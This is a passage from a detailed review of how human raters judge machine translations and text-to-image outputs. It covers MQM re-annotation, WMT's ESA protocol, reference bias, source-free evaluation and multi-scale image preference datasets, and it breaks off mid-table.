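Other variants keep the categories and try to make the marks more consistent. In side-by-side MQM, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2025, raters annotate two translations of the same text together. *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) credits this method with more consistent ratings. This is plausible because a rater who marks a phrase in one version can immediately check the other for the same fault. But each set of marks may then depend on which other translation the rater saw, so, as with MUSHRA, a score from one pairing might not carry over to another.

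Riley and colleagues had raters review texts that already had MQM marks. The raters could delete a mark, change its boundaries, category or severity, or add new marks. The existing marks came from the same rater, a different professional, or software, and the raters weren't told which. The texts were news articles from the 2023 contest.

| Source of the first marks | Kept unchanged | Changed | Deleted | Added |
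|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chinese to English* | | | | |
| Same rater | 81% | 8% | 11% | 30% |
| Another rater | 62% | 13% | 25% | 59% |
| Software | 48% | 23% | 29% | 174% |
| *English to German* | | | | |
| Same rater | 83% | 6% | 10% | 41% |
| Another rater | 67% | 12% | 21% | 55% |
| Software | 48% | 28% | 25% | 202% |

All figures are percentages of the original number of marks, so the last column can exceed 100%. The rows for the same rater show that professionals who reread a translation they had already annotated found 30% to 41% more errors. A single pass evidently misses many errors, so a segment with no marks isn't necessarily free of them.

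A second pass also made separate groups of raters agree more often. Riley and colleagues measured how often two groups agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another. For English to German, agreement rose from 57% to as much as 66% when both groups' marks had a second pass. For Chinese to English, it rose from 53% to as much as 57%. The groups had no raters in common, so they can't have agreed simply by copying each other. Even after two passes, they disagreed on at least a third of the comparisons.

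The risk is that the second rater trusts the first too much. To test this, the researchers added false major-error marks to one or two words that none of the three original raters had marked. Second raters left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. A few raters accounted for much of this, including one who kept 79%. The medians across raters were 9% and 14%.

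Raters who started from the software's marks also came closer to the twice-checked human annotations than raters who started from scratch, without any extra human pass. But the software's marks needed a lot of correction. Professionals starting from scratch had found 2.7 times as many errors as the software.

### WMT in 2025 and 2026

ESA has become WMT's usual protocol. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional annotators used it for every human-rated language pair except English to Korean and Japanese to Chinese, which they rated with MQM. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 pairs rated with ESA. The official data for those pairs no longer show whether an error was one of accuracy or fluency.

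According to Lavie and colleagues, two people rated each translation under ESA, on a scale with labels at 0 (broken), 33 (flawed), 66 (good) and 100 (perfect). All annotators also rated a fixed set of translations to check their reliability. The organisers assigned human raters to the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently, because near-identical translations provide little evidence of which system is better.

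Human ratings changed the results substantially. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one language pair, but people rated it considerably lower than the best systems. The *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) had warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use re-ranking. Such a system produces several candidate translations and keeps the one that an automatic measure scores highest. It can therefore gain points from the measure's mistakes without improving its translations to the same extent.

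Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall, winning in 14 language pairs. The human translations were in the top group for only 6 of 15 pairs. In 2020, it was reasonable to test a protocol by whether it ranked human translations first, but this test works less well now because a protocol that ranks a machine above a person may be right.

WMT (2026) has scheduled its 2026 conference for 28 and 29 October in Budapest, and a limited search in early October found no published results. WMT says people will again rate the systems in the general translation contest. *WMT26 General MT shared task* (Kocmi, 2026) announced up to 20 language pairs and a new feature, extra instructions on how to translate a text. A translation will then have to be faithful to both the source and the instructions, which makes it a little more like a chatbot's reply to a prompt.

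### How well do language models mark errors?

MQM's categories still take considerable human effort to keep, because language models cannot yet mark errors as well as professionals. In the 2025 results, Lavie and colleagues found that automatic raters lagged well behind people at finding errors, marking their boundaries and judging their severity, and that their performance varied greatly between languages. Large language models were good at deciding which of two systems was better overall, but on individual segments they did worse than three older measures that compare a translation with a human one.

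Special test sets also showed that automatic raters could give good scores to fluent text with an irrelevant meaning. The software that predicts speech quality has the same weakness, but the automatic raters have it even though many of them have access to the source.

In a newer test, one model did much better than the others. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used exam-style questions that DeepL had translated from English into nine European languages. Professionals annotated 225 of them, 25 per language. One Danish translation turned a question about stopping distance into one about stopping time. It read well, but a model that answered the English version correctly got the Danish one wrong.

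Four language models then marked the errors, as did xCOMET-XXL, a smaller model built for this purpose. A model's mark counted as a match if its overlap with a human mark covered at least 80% of the shorter mark. Recall is the share of human marks that a model matched. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of the model's marks that were matches.

| | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
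| xCOMET-XXL | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| LLaMA-4 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the errors that professionals had marked, but most of the errors it marked were ones they had marked too (its figures imply a precision of roughly 0.7). Its F1 ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language. Thellmann and colleagues also noticed that it sometimes missed subtle differences in meaning, which a fidelity check most needs to catch. Newer models may do better.

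It's hard to say how far this is from human performance, because only one professional annotated each language. Even professionals don't agree closely on where errors are. Riley and colleagues compared marks character by character, with half credit when the severities differed, and found an F1 of only 0.31 to 0.35 between professionals working from scratch. On a similar measure that ignores severity, GPT-5.2 scored 0.48 against Thellmann and colleagues' professionals. The texts and scoring rules differ, so these scores can't show whether GPT-5.2 agrees with people better than they agree with each other. But a model could score well below 1 and still do as well as a second human rater.

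None of these scores measures whether the model assigned the right error category. A model could highlight "five" and label it awkward style, and the match would still count in full. Anyone who wants to use a model's marks to separate accuracy from fluency would also have to test its category labels.

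## Should translation raters see the source text or a reference translation?

MQM and ESA raters read the source text, so they have to know both languages. Direct assessment, which WMT adopted in 2017, asked raters for a single score from 0 to 100. Raters often saw a reference translation (a human translation of the same text) instead of the source, in which case they only needed to read the target language.

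Suppose the leaflet about tablets was originally in German. A rater who sees only the English "take the tablets at five" has no reason to object. A rater with a reference translation that says "at nine" will notice the difference, and so will one who can read the German source. But if the human who wrote the reference translation put "five" by mistake and the machine correctly wrote "nine", the rater with the reference will mark down the correct version.

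| Shown with the output | Who can rate | What they can catch | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Anyone fluent in the target language | Bad grammar, nonsense, contradictions | Missing fluent changes of meaning |
| Reference translation | Anyone fluent in the target language | Differences from the human translation | Penalising correct outputs that differ from it |
| Source text | Bilingual people | Changed, missing or added meaning | Too few raters, or raters with a weak grasp of the source language |
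| Both | Bilingual people | The same, with help on hard passages | Comparing the two translations and skipping the source |

### The case for a reference translation

*Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Ma, Graham and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual rating screen. The reference translation appears in grey, with the machine's output below it in black. Raters say how much they agree that the black text adequately expresses the meaning of the grey text. Researchers adjust for each rater's tendency to score high or low, then average at least 15 ratings per translation.

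Ma and colleagues argue for showing raters the reference instead of the source because more people can do the rating, reading the source takes longer, and bilingual raters differ in how well they know the source language. They also object to showing both texts. Crowd workers tend to ignore anything they don't need, so some would use the source and others wouldn't.

When raters judge translations against a reference translation, they can't also rate that reference. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) explains how this affected WMT's 2019 contest, which showed raters the source text for some language pairs and a reference translation for others. When raters saw the source, organisers could include the human translation among the systems being rated. For German to English, where raters saw a reference, organisers needed a second human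 translation to compare with the machines.

### Do scores depend on which reference translation raters see?

Reference bias occurs when a translation's score depends on how closely its wording matches the reference translation. *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation* (Fomicheva and Specia, 2016) tested for it with 100 machine translations from Chinese to English. Each source sentence also had four reference translations, each by a different professional team. Twenty native English speakers were split into four groups of five, and each group saw a different team's reference. They rated how much of the reference's meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). Five more people rated the same machine translations against the Chinese source.

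The four groups rated the same machine translations, but their average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74. Agreement was also slightly higher between people who shared a reference translation (kappa 0.197) than between people who didn't (0.163). The bilingual raters' kappa was 0.190. Fomicheva and Specia had picked outputs whose similarity to the four human translations varied a lot, so the reference's effect on scores is probably smaller for ordinary text.

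For one sentence, the machine wrote "But all this is beyond the control of you", which is close to the literal Chinese. Its average score depended on the reference translation:

| Reference translation | Average score |
|---|---|
| But all this is beyond your control. | 3.4 |
| But you can't choose that. | 2.8 |
| However, you cannot choose yourself. | 2.0 |
| However, not everything is up to you to decide. | 2.0 |

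Fomicheva and Specia regard the reference and the machine translation as different ways to say the same thing, and conclude that raters penalized unfamiliar wording. But "not everything is up to you" implies that the reader controls some things, while the machine's sentence implies that the reader controls nothing. A careful rater who follows the instructions should take points off for that difference. The machine still loses points for a faithful translation, but this may be because the reference has a different meaning, not because raters prefer its wording.

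Ma and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the confidence intervals around the two kappas were too narrow. The recalculated intervals overlapped, although that doesn't prove there is no difference. Ma and colleagues also argued that the gap of 0.76 points between the highest and lowest group averages could simply reflect differences in how strict the raters were, since raters given the same reference translation differed by up to 0.97.

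That argument compares averages of five people with single people, who vary more. Within the four groups, the gap between the strictest and most lenient rater ranged from 0.55 to 0.97 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.33. The average of five such raters has a standard error of about 0.33/√5, or 0.15. Chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest of four group averages about 0.3 points apart, well short of the observed 0.76. This rough estimate assumes that strict raters were spread randomly over the groups, but it suggests that the choice of reference translation did shift the scores.

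Ma and colleagues also ran a new experiment on the same 100 outputs and 70 more from English to Spanish. Professional translators corrected each output, seeing the source but no reference translation. Crowd workers then rated every output twice by direct assessment, once against an ordinary reference translation and once against its corrected version. The corrected version should differ from the output only where the output was wrong, so unusual wording shouldn't lower its score against that version. If reference bias were strong, many good but unusual translations would score high against the corrected version and low against the ordinary reference.

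Very few did. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.885 for Chinese to English and 0.854 for English to Spanish. BLEU, an automatic measure that counts word sequences shared with a reference translation, correlated with the ratings against corrected versions at only 0.399 and 0.588. Differences in wording evidently affected people's ratings much less than they affected BLEU scores.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Ma and colleagues used one ordinary reference translation per sentence, and correlation ignores any constant shift in scores, so their experiment couldn't have detected the differences in average score that Fomicheva and Specia found between groups. It shows that people given a particular reference translation put the outputs in nearly the right order. That finding is more useful for a contest in which every system is judged against the same reference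 than for comparing scores from tests that use different references.

### One correct answer among many

A reference translation is a much less definite standard than a clean recording. The four teams in Fomicheva and Specia's data followed the same guidelines, which stressed faithfulness to the source, yet the average Meteor similarity between their translations was only 0.33. Meteor measures shared words and word order on a scale from 0 to 1.

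Ma and colleagues found a good example in one of the few outputs that scored high against the corrected version and low against the ordinary one. The machine translated "A straightforward man" as "un hombre sencillo", roughly an uncomplicated man, and the human translator wrote "un hombre sincero", a sincere man. Ma and colleagues accept both as correct, but a rater who sees only the two Spanish phrases has good reason to think the machine got the meaning wrong.

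Source texts are sometimes ambiguous. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) uses the sentence "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", which doesn't indicate whose proposal it was. The human translator who writes the reference may choose Mohan, perhaps because the target language requires a choice. A machine translation that chooses Ravi, or keeps the ambiguity, disagrees with the reference but is no less faithful to the source.

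Reference translations also contain mistakes. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, another output with mismatched scores was a good translation whose reference was wrong. Freitag and colleagues had professionals annotate translations from WMT's 2020 contest with MQM and found that human translators added content more often than machines did. A rater who sees only the human translation might mark down a faithful output for lacking those additions. In WMT's 2025 contest, Kocmi and colleagues placed the human translations in the third group of systems for English to Russian and in the fourth for English to Serbian. A rater who used them as the standard would have compared some outputs with a worse translation.

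Gain and colleagues therefore want faithfulness judged against the source, with any reference translation serving only as extra evidence. Showing both doesn't guarantee this. COMET, an automatic measure, receives the source, the output and a reference translation, but evidently relies mostly on the reference. When they replaced one of its inputs with text from an unrelated example, an unrelated source lowered the average score for good German-to-English translations from 0.890 to 0.846, while an unrelated reference lowered it to 0.428.

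Human raters may not behave like COMET, but Ma and colleagues worry that crowd workers would take the same shortcut. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the reference translations and counting how often raters who see both the source and the reference mark down a correct output.

### How many errors can raters find without the source?

In *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Picinini and Castilho (2025) had four professional translators who work for eBay rate translations from English into Brazilian Portuguese without seeing the source or a reference translation. The translators also marked errors with MQM categories. The texts were travel reviews and customer help pages totaling 124 sentences, and the translators could read each document in full. A week later, the translators repeated the work with the English source alongside.

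Seeing the source hardly changed the average ratings. On a five-point scale, one system scored 3.8 both times and the other scored 4.7 without the source and 4.6 with it. Picinini and Castilho judged that 325 of the 333 errors the translators had reported, or 98%, were detectable from the Portuguese alone. For example, anyone who read the whole review could see that something was wrong when one system used three different Portuguese words for the Great Wall of China, including the word for an interior wall.

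This doesn't mean that raters without the source would find 98% of errors. One translator marked 6 errors in the single-system test without the source and 17 with it. Part of that increase may come from reading the text a second time, since Riley and colleagues found that second passes turn up many new errors. The raters also knew English, which can help in recognizing a mistranslation without the source. When a system translated "guest" on a shopping site with the Portuguese word for a hotel guest, a translator could easily work out what had happened, but someone who knows only Portuguese might just find the phrase odd.

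Six of the eight errors that a reader could find only by checking the source were major. One translation left out a sentence telling customers that they need an account to bid in an auction, and the remaining text read well without it. Such errors may make up a larger share now, because the translations date from February 2024 and more fluent systems make fewer errors that a reader can spot from the translation alone.

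### Whole documents instead of single sentences

Even bilingual raters can miss errors if they see one sentence at a time. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018) claimed that Microsoft's Chinese-to-English system had reached human parity, defined as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. The scores came from bilingual crowd workers, who rated isolated sentences against the source.

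Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, retested the claim with the same translations. Professional translators chose between the human and the machine version of 55 news articles and of single sentences, without knowing which was which. Four of them saw the Chinese and chose the version that better expressed its meaning. Another four saw only the English and chose the better English text. The table shows how often they preferred the human translation, leaving out ties:

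| | Single sentences | Whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Source visible | 86 of 189 (46%) | 104 of 178 (58%) |
| Source hidden | 106 of 172 (62%) | 99 of 143 (69%) |

When raters could see the source, they had no significant preference on single sentences, which matches Microsoft's result. On whole documents, they significantly preferred the human translation. If we treat each choice as independent, the change from 46% to 58% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the smaller change in the bottom row could be.

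Läubli and colleagues looked at articles where the verdict had changed and found inconsistencies that raters can't see in single sentences. In one article about a phone app, the human translator always used the name "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". A rater who sees only one of the last two names has little reason to object.

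Raters who didn't see the source favoured the human translation more than those who did, which surprised Läubli and colleagues, who had expected fluency to be the machine's strength. The machine may have translated more literally, and native Chinese speakers, who were the majority of the raters who saw the source, may have found this more acceptable. But the two rows also had different raters and questions, so they don't isolate the effect of showing the source.

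*Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) raises another objection to the parity claim: raters who aren't expert translators may miss subtle differences. It also questions the test set because some of the "Chinese" sentences had been translated from English, which may have made them easier for a machine to translate back. Läubli and colleagues avoided this problem by using only articles originally written in Chinese.

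Document context may matter less for newer systems. *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, a 2025 paper by Ahrii Kim, appears in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*. The system that Läubli and colleagues tested translated each sentence separately, so it could not keep a name consistent. In the 2025 contest, GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents. Llama-3.1-8B did so for only 27%, mostly because weaker models reach their length limits or lose the paragraph breaks. Document context should therefore still help raters tell systems apart.

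### What WMT raters see now

In 2025, WMT's human raters judged translations against the source rather than a reference translation. The ESA screen shows several segments of a document at once, with the source beside the translation, and raters score human translations along with the machine translations.

The source is no longer always text. For speech, raters could play the original video. This matters because the systems received automatic transcripts, which contain errors, so a translation can be faithful to the transcript but not to what the speaker said. For social media posts, raters saw a screenshot of the conversation.

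Finding bilingual raters remains difficult, and WMT recruited different kinds of raters for different languages. Professional translators rated English to Estonian, while linguists, researchers and students at Charles University rated the Czech pairs. A paid bilingual crowd covered six languages, including Maasai and Bhojpuri. English to Japanese had 40 raters, English to Maasai had four, and Czech to German had one.

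Raters who knew both languages didn't always agree either. When all the raters for a language pair scored the same translations, the average correlation between them was 0.85 for Bhojpuri but 0.17 for Maasai.

Raters don't always see the whole document. For the two language pairs that used MQM, the organisers cut texts to at most 12 source sentences to limit fatigue. They split stories into pieces of that length and treated each piece as a separate document, so a rater could miss a change in a character's name between pieces.

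## Can raters judge an image's match to its prompt apart from its beauty?

An image is faithful to its prompt if it shows what the prompt asks for, so very different pictures of "a red bicycle by a canal" can all be completely faithful. Flaws such as blur or a hand with six fingers make an image less clean. Raters also respond to beauty, which isn't quite the same as cleanliness, because a flawless picture can still be dull.

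Raters have the prompt on screen, so their ratings are reference-anchored whichever question they answer. Datasets differ mainly in whether raters only pick the better image or judge match to the prompt and appearance separately.

Raters may be judging an image against a reworded prompt rather than the one the user wrote. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) took many of its prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into an image generator. About 15% of these named one artist, Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mentioned the art website ArtStation. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each prompt as one plain sentence before generating any images. One prompt had asked for a Star Wars portrait of Robert Redford as the character Jacen Solo, but the rewritten version doesn't mention Redford, so a picture without him could match it perfectly. The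 guidelines also warn raters that machine translation may have garbled some names, so at least some raters were apparently comparing images with a translated prompt.

### One choice for everything

The earliest version of this dataset had no hired raters, so it needed no instructions. For *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) downloaded the history of a Discord channel where people typed prompts to a bot. The bot usually returned four images, and the user could send one back for refinement. The researchers treated that image as preferred, which gave them 25,205 choices by 2,659 people.

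They then tested how well software could predict these choices. CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, picked the right image 33% of the time. A scorer trained on people's ratings of beauty, which doesn't use the prompt, was right 31% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 26% of the time, and humans scored 42%. The match and beauty scores predicted the choices about equally well, but neither was very accurate.

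Paid raters who don't want the image themselves need to be told what "better" means. Zhan, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Refinement with Image Pivot for Text-to-Image Generation*, told raters how to choose when looks and match conflict. Raters should prefer image A if image B matches the prompt "only slightly better" and either A is more beautiful and better made or B is badly distorted and blurry. When the two images look about equally good, raters should decide mainly by the match.

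Zhan and colleagues adapted this instruction from the guidelines by Wu, Hao and colleagues, where the first rule is stronger. Under that rule, A wins "even if" B aligns better with the prompt, no matter how much better. One example uses the prompt "a cat with two horns on its head". One image gives the cat elf ears instead of horns, and the other is blurry, with repeated and malformed parts. Raters should rank the cat with elf ears first.

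A reward model trained on such labels can't learn how much match is worth, because the match doesn't affect the label once one image looks clearly better. The two rules can even contradict each other. Suppose that "clearly better-looking" means a lead of at least two points out of five, and take three images made from the same prompt:

| | Looks | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Image X | 5 | 1 |
| Image Y | 4 | 3 |
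| Image Z | 3 | 5 |

Suppose image X is beautiful but ignores the prompt, Z is plainer but follows it completely, and Y falls between them on both counts. X and Y look about equally good, so raters choose Y because it matches the prompt better. They choose Z over Y for the same reason. But X looks clearly better than Z, so they choose X over Z. No set of single scores can reproduce all three preferences. Since each image wins once and loses once, Bradley–Terry training would give all three the same reward, even though only Z follows the prompt completely.

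Real raters don't apply a fixed threshold, so the contradictions in real data will be messier than this. For the training set, they also ranked four images at a time, and a ranking can't contain a loop, so they had to break it somewhere. Because the adapted instruction says "slightly", it no longer favors X over Z, which matches the prompt far better, but it doesn't tell the rater which one should win. Zhan and colleagues used their adapted instruction to compare systems, whereas raters followed the stronger original for a training set.

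That dataset contains 798,090 choices by a team of 57 people. Two raters agreed 61.6% to 93.1% of the time, depending on which pair of generators they were comparing, and chance agreement would be 50%. Agreement was lowest for images of similar quality.

Some evidence suggests that the choices do follow looks. Wu, Huang and Wei (2024), in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation*, report that the prompt-blind beauty scorer predicted 76.8% of the choices in the test set, against 65.1% for CLIP. But CLIP did better on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset from a website that simply asked users to choose the better of two images, predicting 60.8% of choices against the beauty scorer's 56.8%.

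The instruction may not explain this gap. The Human Preference Score v2 test set mixes strong and weak generators, so its images differ more in obvious quality than those in Pick-a-Pic, which came mainly from variants of Stable Diffusion. The size of the gap is also in doubt, because Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, ran the same kind of test on the same dataset and got 72.6% for the beauty scorer and 71.2% for CLIP.

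### Separate scales, then a ranking

*ImageReward* combined separate ratings with an overall choice. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired annotators through a professional company and gave them 4 to 9 images for each prompt. The work had three stages:

1. The annotator put the prompt in a category, such as people or food, and flagged it if it was unclear or offensive.
2. They rated each image from 1 to 7 for alignment, "fidelity" and overall quality, and ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies or violent content.
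3. They ranked the images by dragging them into five slots, with at most two images in a slot.

What *ImageReward* calls "fidelity" is mostly cleanliness. Annotators had to judge whether things had their proper shape, so a Spider-Man with three legs would lose points whatever the prompt said. Fidelity to the prompt comes under "alignment".

The annotators also got a rule for conflicts. Freedom from flaws and harmful content usually outranks the match to the prompt, but an image that matches clearly better wins if it is only slightly worse in the other respects. This rule is closer to a trade-off than the one for the horned cat, which may be why CLIP and the beauty scorer did about equally well on these rankings in the comparison by Wu, Huang and Wei, getting 57.1% and 57.4% of them right.

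After two months, the project had 136,892 pairwise comparisons for 8,878 prompts. Two annotators agreed on the better image 65.3% of the time, and two of the researchers agreed 71.2% of the time. Although Xu and colleagues collected separate ratings, they trained their reward model only on the rankings. The ratings aren't an independent check on the rankings, because the software rejected any ranking inconsistent with the scores the annotator had already given.

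Zhang and colleagues made the separate scales part of the training data. Their Multi-dimensional Human Preference (MHP) dataset contains 918,315 pairs of images from nine generators. Annotators gave both images in a pair a grade from 1 to 5 on four scales:

- aesthetics, which covers composition, colour, light and style
- detail quality, which covers texture, blur and distorted faces or hands
- semantic alignment, which covers whether the objects, numbers, attributes and positions in the prompt are right and whether anything is missing or superfluous
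- overall quality

Three people from a pool of 170 annotated each pair, and inspectors checked a fifth of the work. The researchers then reduced each pair of grades to a win, a loss or a tie, so a 5 against a 1 counts the same as a 5 against a 4. The dataset separates the qualities but doesn't record how far apart the images were on any of them.

### Marking the flaw and the unmet word

Liang, He and colleagues (2023), in *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked raters to show what was wrong before they gave a score, much as MQM does for translation. Their dataset, RichHF-18K, covers about 18,000 images from Pick-a-Pic. Three of the 27 trained annotators worked on each image:

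1. They read the prompt and clicked on each spot in the image that looked malformed or implausible, and on each spot that contradicted the prompt. A click covered a small disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height.
2. They clicked on the words in the prompt that the image had left out or got wrong.
3. They gave four grades from 1 to 5, for plausibility, alignment, aesthetics and overall quality.

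If the prompt asks for a red bicycle and the bicycle is blue, the rater clicks on both the bicycle and the word "red". If there is no bicycle, the rater has nowhere in the picture to click and marks only the word "bicycle", as in MQM. If the picture shows the wrong number of objects, the rater marks only the number in the prompt.

Raters marked faults and graded the image on the same screen, so that they would base their grades on the faults they had marked. Plausibility grades therefore depend on how evenly raters look for faults. Liang and colleagues noticed that raters marked faces and hands more than necessary, partly because people naturally pay attention to them. They gave raters frequent feedback to reduce this and consider the remaining problem minor.

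All three annotators gave the same grade for about 25% of the images, and their grades were within one point of each other for about 85%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because most grades were near the middle of the scale, which makes close grades likely even by chance. If three people picked grades at random, with a 40% chance of a 3, a 25% chance each of a 2 or a 4, and a 5% chance each of a 1 or a 5, they would agree exactly about 10% of the time and come within one point about 51% of the time. The annotators clearly agreed more often than that, but a single annotator's grade is still a rough measure.

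The three projects use different names for similar things:

| | Match to the prompt | Freedom from flaws | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Alignment | "Fidelity" | Partly under "fidelity" |
| MHP | Semantic alignment | Detail quality | Aesthetics |
| RichHF-18K | Alignment | Plausibility | Aesthetics |

### Do the scales measure different things?

Zhang and colleagues argue that people's preferences on the MHP scales are not all strongly correlated. They infer this from how well various models predicted each kind of label, not from correlations between the annotators' own grades. The figures below are the percentages of labels each model predicted correctly. MPS is Zhang and colleagues' model, trained on all four scales.

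| | Aesthetics | Alignment | Detail | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty scorer, which can't see the prompt | 82.9 | 69.4 | 60.3 | 62.9 |
| CLIP | 68.1 | 82.7 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| MPS | 83.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 74.2 |

The beauty scorer chose the image that better matched the prompt 69.4% of the time without access to the prompt. It could do this only if the more beautiful image was often also the better match.

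The table allows a rough estimate of how often the aesthetics and alignment ratings favored different images. Let *q* be the share of pairs in which the same image won on both. If the scorer's mistakes about aesthetics were unrelated to alignment, its accuracy on alignment would be 0.829*q* + 0.171(1 − *q*). Setting this equal to 0.694 gives *q* ≈ 0.79. The same calculation for CLIP, starting from alignment, gives 0.78. Raters would therefore have picked different winners on the two scales in about a fifth of the pairs. The true share of disagreements may be larger, because each scorer probably responds a little to both qualities, which would make the estimate of *q* too high.

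The published version of this table also lists two older models, HPS and HPS v2, whose results differ by no more than 0.01 percentage points on any of the four scales, although the two models differ by ten points on another test in the same paper. This suggests a copying error, and there may be others, so the table's results call for some caution.

Even if *q* is right, it doesn't prove a halo effect, because about 80% of the MHP pairs compared images from different generators, and some generators make images that are both more beautiful and closer to the prompt.

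RichHF-18K is more useful here because most of its images came from variants of one generator. Liang and colleagues trained a network that sees only the image to predict the annotators' grades. Its predictions correlated with the grades at 0.495 for plausibility and 0.370 for aesthetics, but only 0.108 for alignment. If annotators had simply given good-looking images high marks for alignment, the network should have been able to predict those marks too. It mostly couldn't, so the alignment grades seem to depend on something that isn't visible in the image alone. Having raters first mark the prompt words that the image failed to match may have helped, but no comparison group skipped this step.

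Liang and colleagues' own model, which sees both the image and the prompt, also had the most trouble predicting alignment. Its predictions correlated with the alignment grades at 0.474, against 0.693 for plausibility. *ImageDoctor* (2025) reports a newer model, trained on the same dataset, that reached 0.808 for alignment. Predictions can't correlate with a set of ratings more strongly than the square root of the ratings' reliability, so the reliability of the averaged alignment grades must be about 0.65 or higher. Noise in the grades is therefore unlikely to explain the earlier model's low correlation, and that model evidently failed to capture much of what the raters saw.

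The evidence from *ImageReward* is more ambiguous. Many users add phrases such as "8k" or "highly detailed" to improve the picture. Xu and colleagues found that as these phrases made up more of the prompt, average ratings generally rose for alignment as well as for "fidelity" and overall quality. They conclude that the phrases help the generator to some extent. But a prompt made up largely of such phrases also names fewer things that the generator can get wrong, and raters may have judged the match more generously when the picture was attractive. Xu and colleagues suggest that very poor image quality may affect people's judgement of whether the right object is there. That needn't be bias, since a badly drawn object may be unrecognisable.

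### What an overall choice leaves out

In the MHP table, MPS predicted about 84% or 85% of the labels on each specific scale but only 74.2% of the overall labels. Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate model for each scale, and the overall labels were again the hardest to predict, at 73.5% compared with 76.8% to 80.5% for the others. We would expect this if annotators privately decided how much weight to give each quality.

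Zhan and colleagues' comparison shows how much an overall preference can hide. Their annotators chose between images and also rated each image's relevance to the prompt from 0 (no key elements present) to 2 (a perfect match). The researchers compared two ways of improving Stable Diffusion 1.4. One retrained the generator with ImageReward's scores, and the other used a language model to expand the user's prompt without changing the generator.

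| | Average relevance | Preferred to the retrained generator | Tied | Not preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained generator | 1.42 | – | – | – |
| Expanded prompts | 1.45 | 53% | 27% | 20% |
| Both together | 1.44 | 64% | 25% | 11% |

Raters clearly preferred the versions with expanded prompts, but gave them nearly the same relevance scores as the retrained generator. Unless the three-point scale was too coarse to register real improvements, most of the preference must have come from something other than the match to the prompt, presumably the images' looks. Someone who saw only the preferences might easily conclude that the expanded prompts made the generator follow instructions better.

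However, overall choices don't always favour looks. Liang and colleagues compared their annotators' grades with scores from PickScore, a model trained on the choices in Pick-a-Pic. The correlation was 0.346 for alignment, 0.131 for aesthetics and 0.01 for plausibility. PickScore's scores apparently reflect how well an image matches its prompt more than whether it avoids flaws such as malformed hands. Its makers designed it to compare images made from the same prompt, so correlations across different prompts may understate how well it detects flaws. Still, it seems a single overall label can favour either looks or a match to the prompt, depending on who chooses and what they have been told.

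### Checking the prompt piece by piece

Even a question that is only about the match can take several forms. Wiles, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko*, collected about 108,000 ratings of images by four generators, using four rating templates:

- In the Likert template, raters give one grade for how well the image matches the prompt.
- In the word-level template, they judge the individual words of the prompt, as in RichHF-18K.
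- In the question-by-question template, they answer a list of questions that software has written from the prompt.
- In the side-by-side template, they choose between two images or answer "unsure".

For the red bicycle by a canal, the questions might be whether there is a bicycle, whether it is red, whether there is a canal, and whether the bicycle is beside it. An image of a blue bicycle by a canal would get three out of four, or 0.75. An image with a canal but no bicycle would get 0.25, because it also fails the questions about the bicycle's colour and position. This scoring makes the weights explicit, as MQM's penalty points do, but it weights every question equally by default.

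Wiles and colleagues used two sets of about 1,000 prompts. They took the first from existing collections. For the second, they had a language model write prompts that test particular skills, such as counting or showing text. The table gives the agreement between raters as Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged over the generators or pairs of generators:

| | Existing prompts | Skill prompts |
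|---|---|---|
| Likert | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Word-level | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Question-by-question | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Side-by-side | 0.45 | 0.49 |

Raters agreed more when the judgement was broken into smaller pieces, although on the existing prompts, asking questions raised agreement only slightly over asking for a single grade. Side-by-side choices had the lowest agreement. The template does not fully explain this, because raters can often agree easily that two images are both good but struggle to agree on which is better.

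The choice of template could also change which generator looked best. These are the average scores on the existing prompts, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Likert | Word-level | Question-by-question |
|---|---|---|---|
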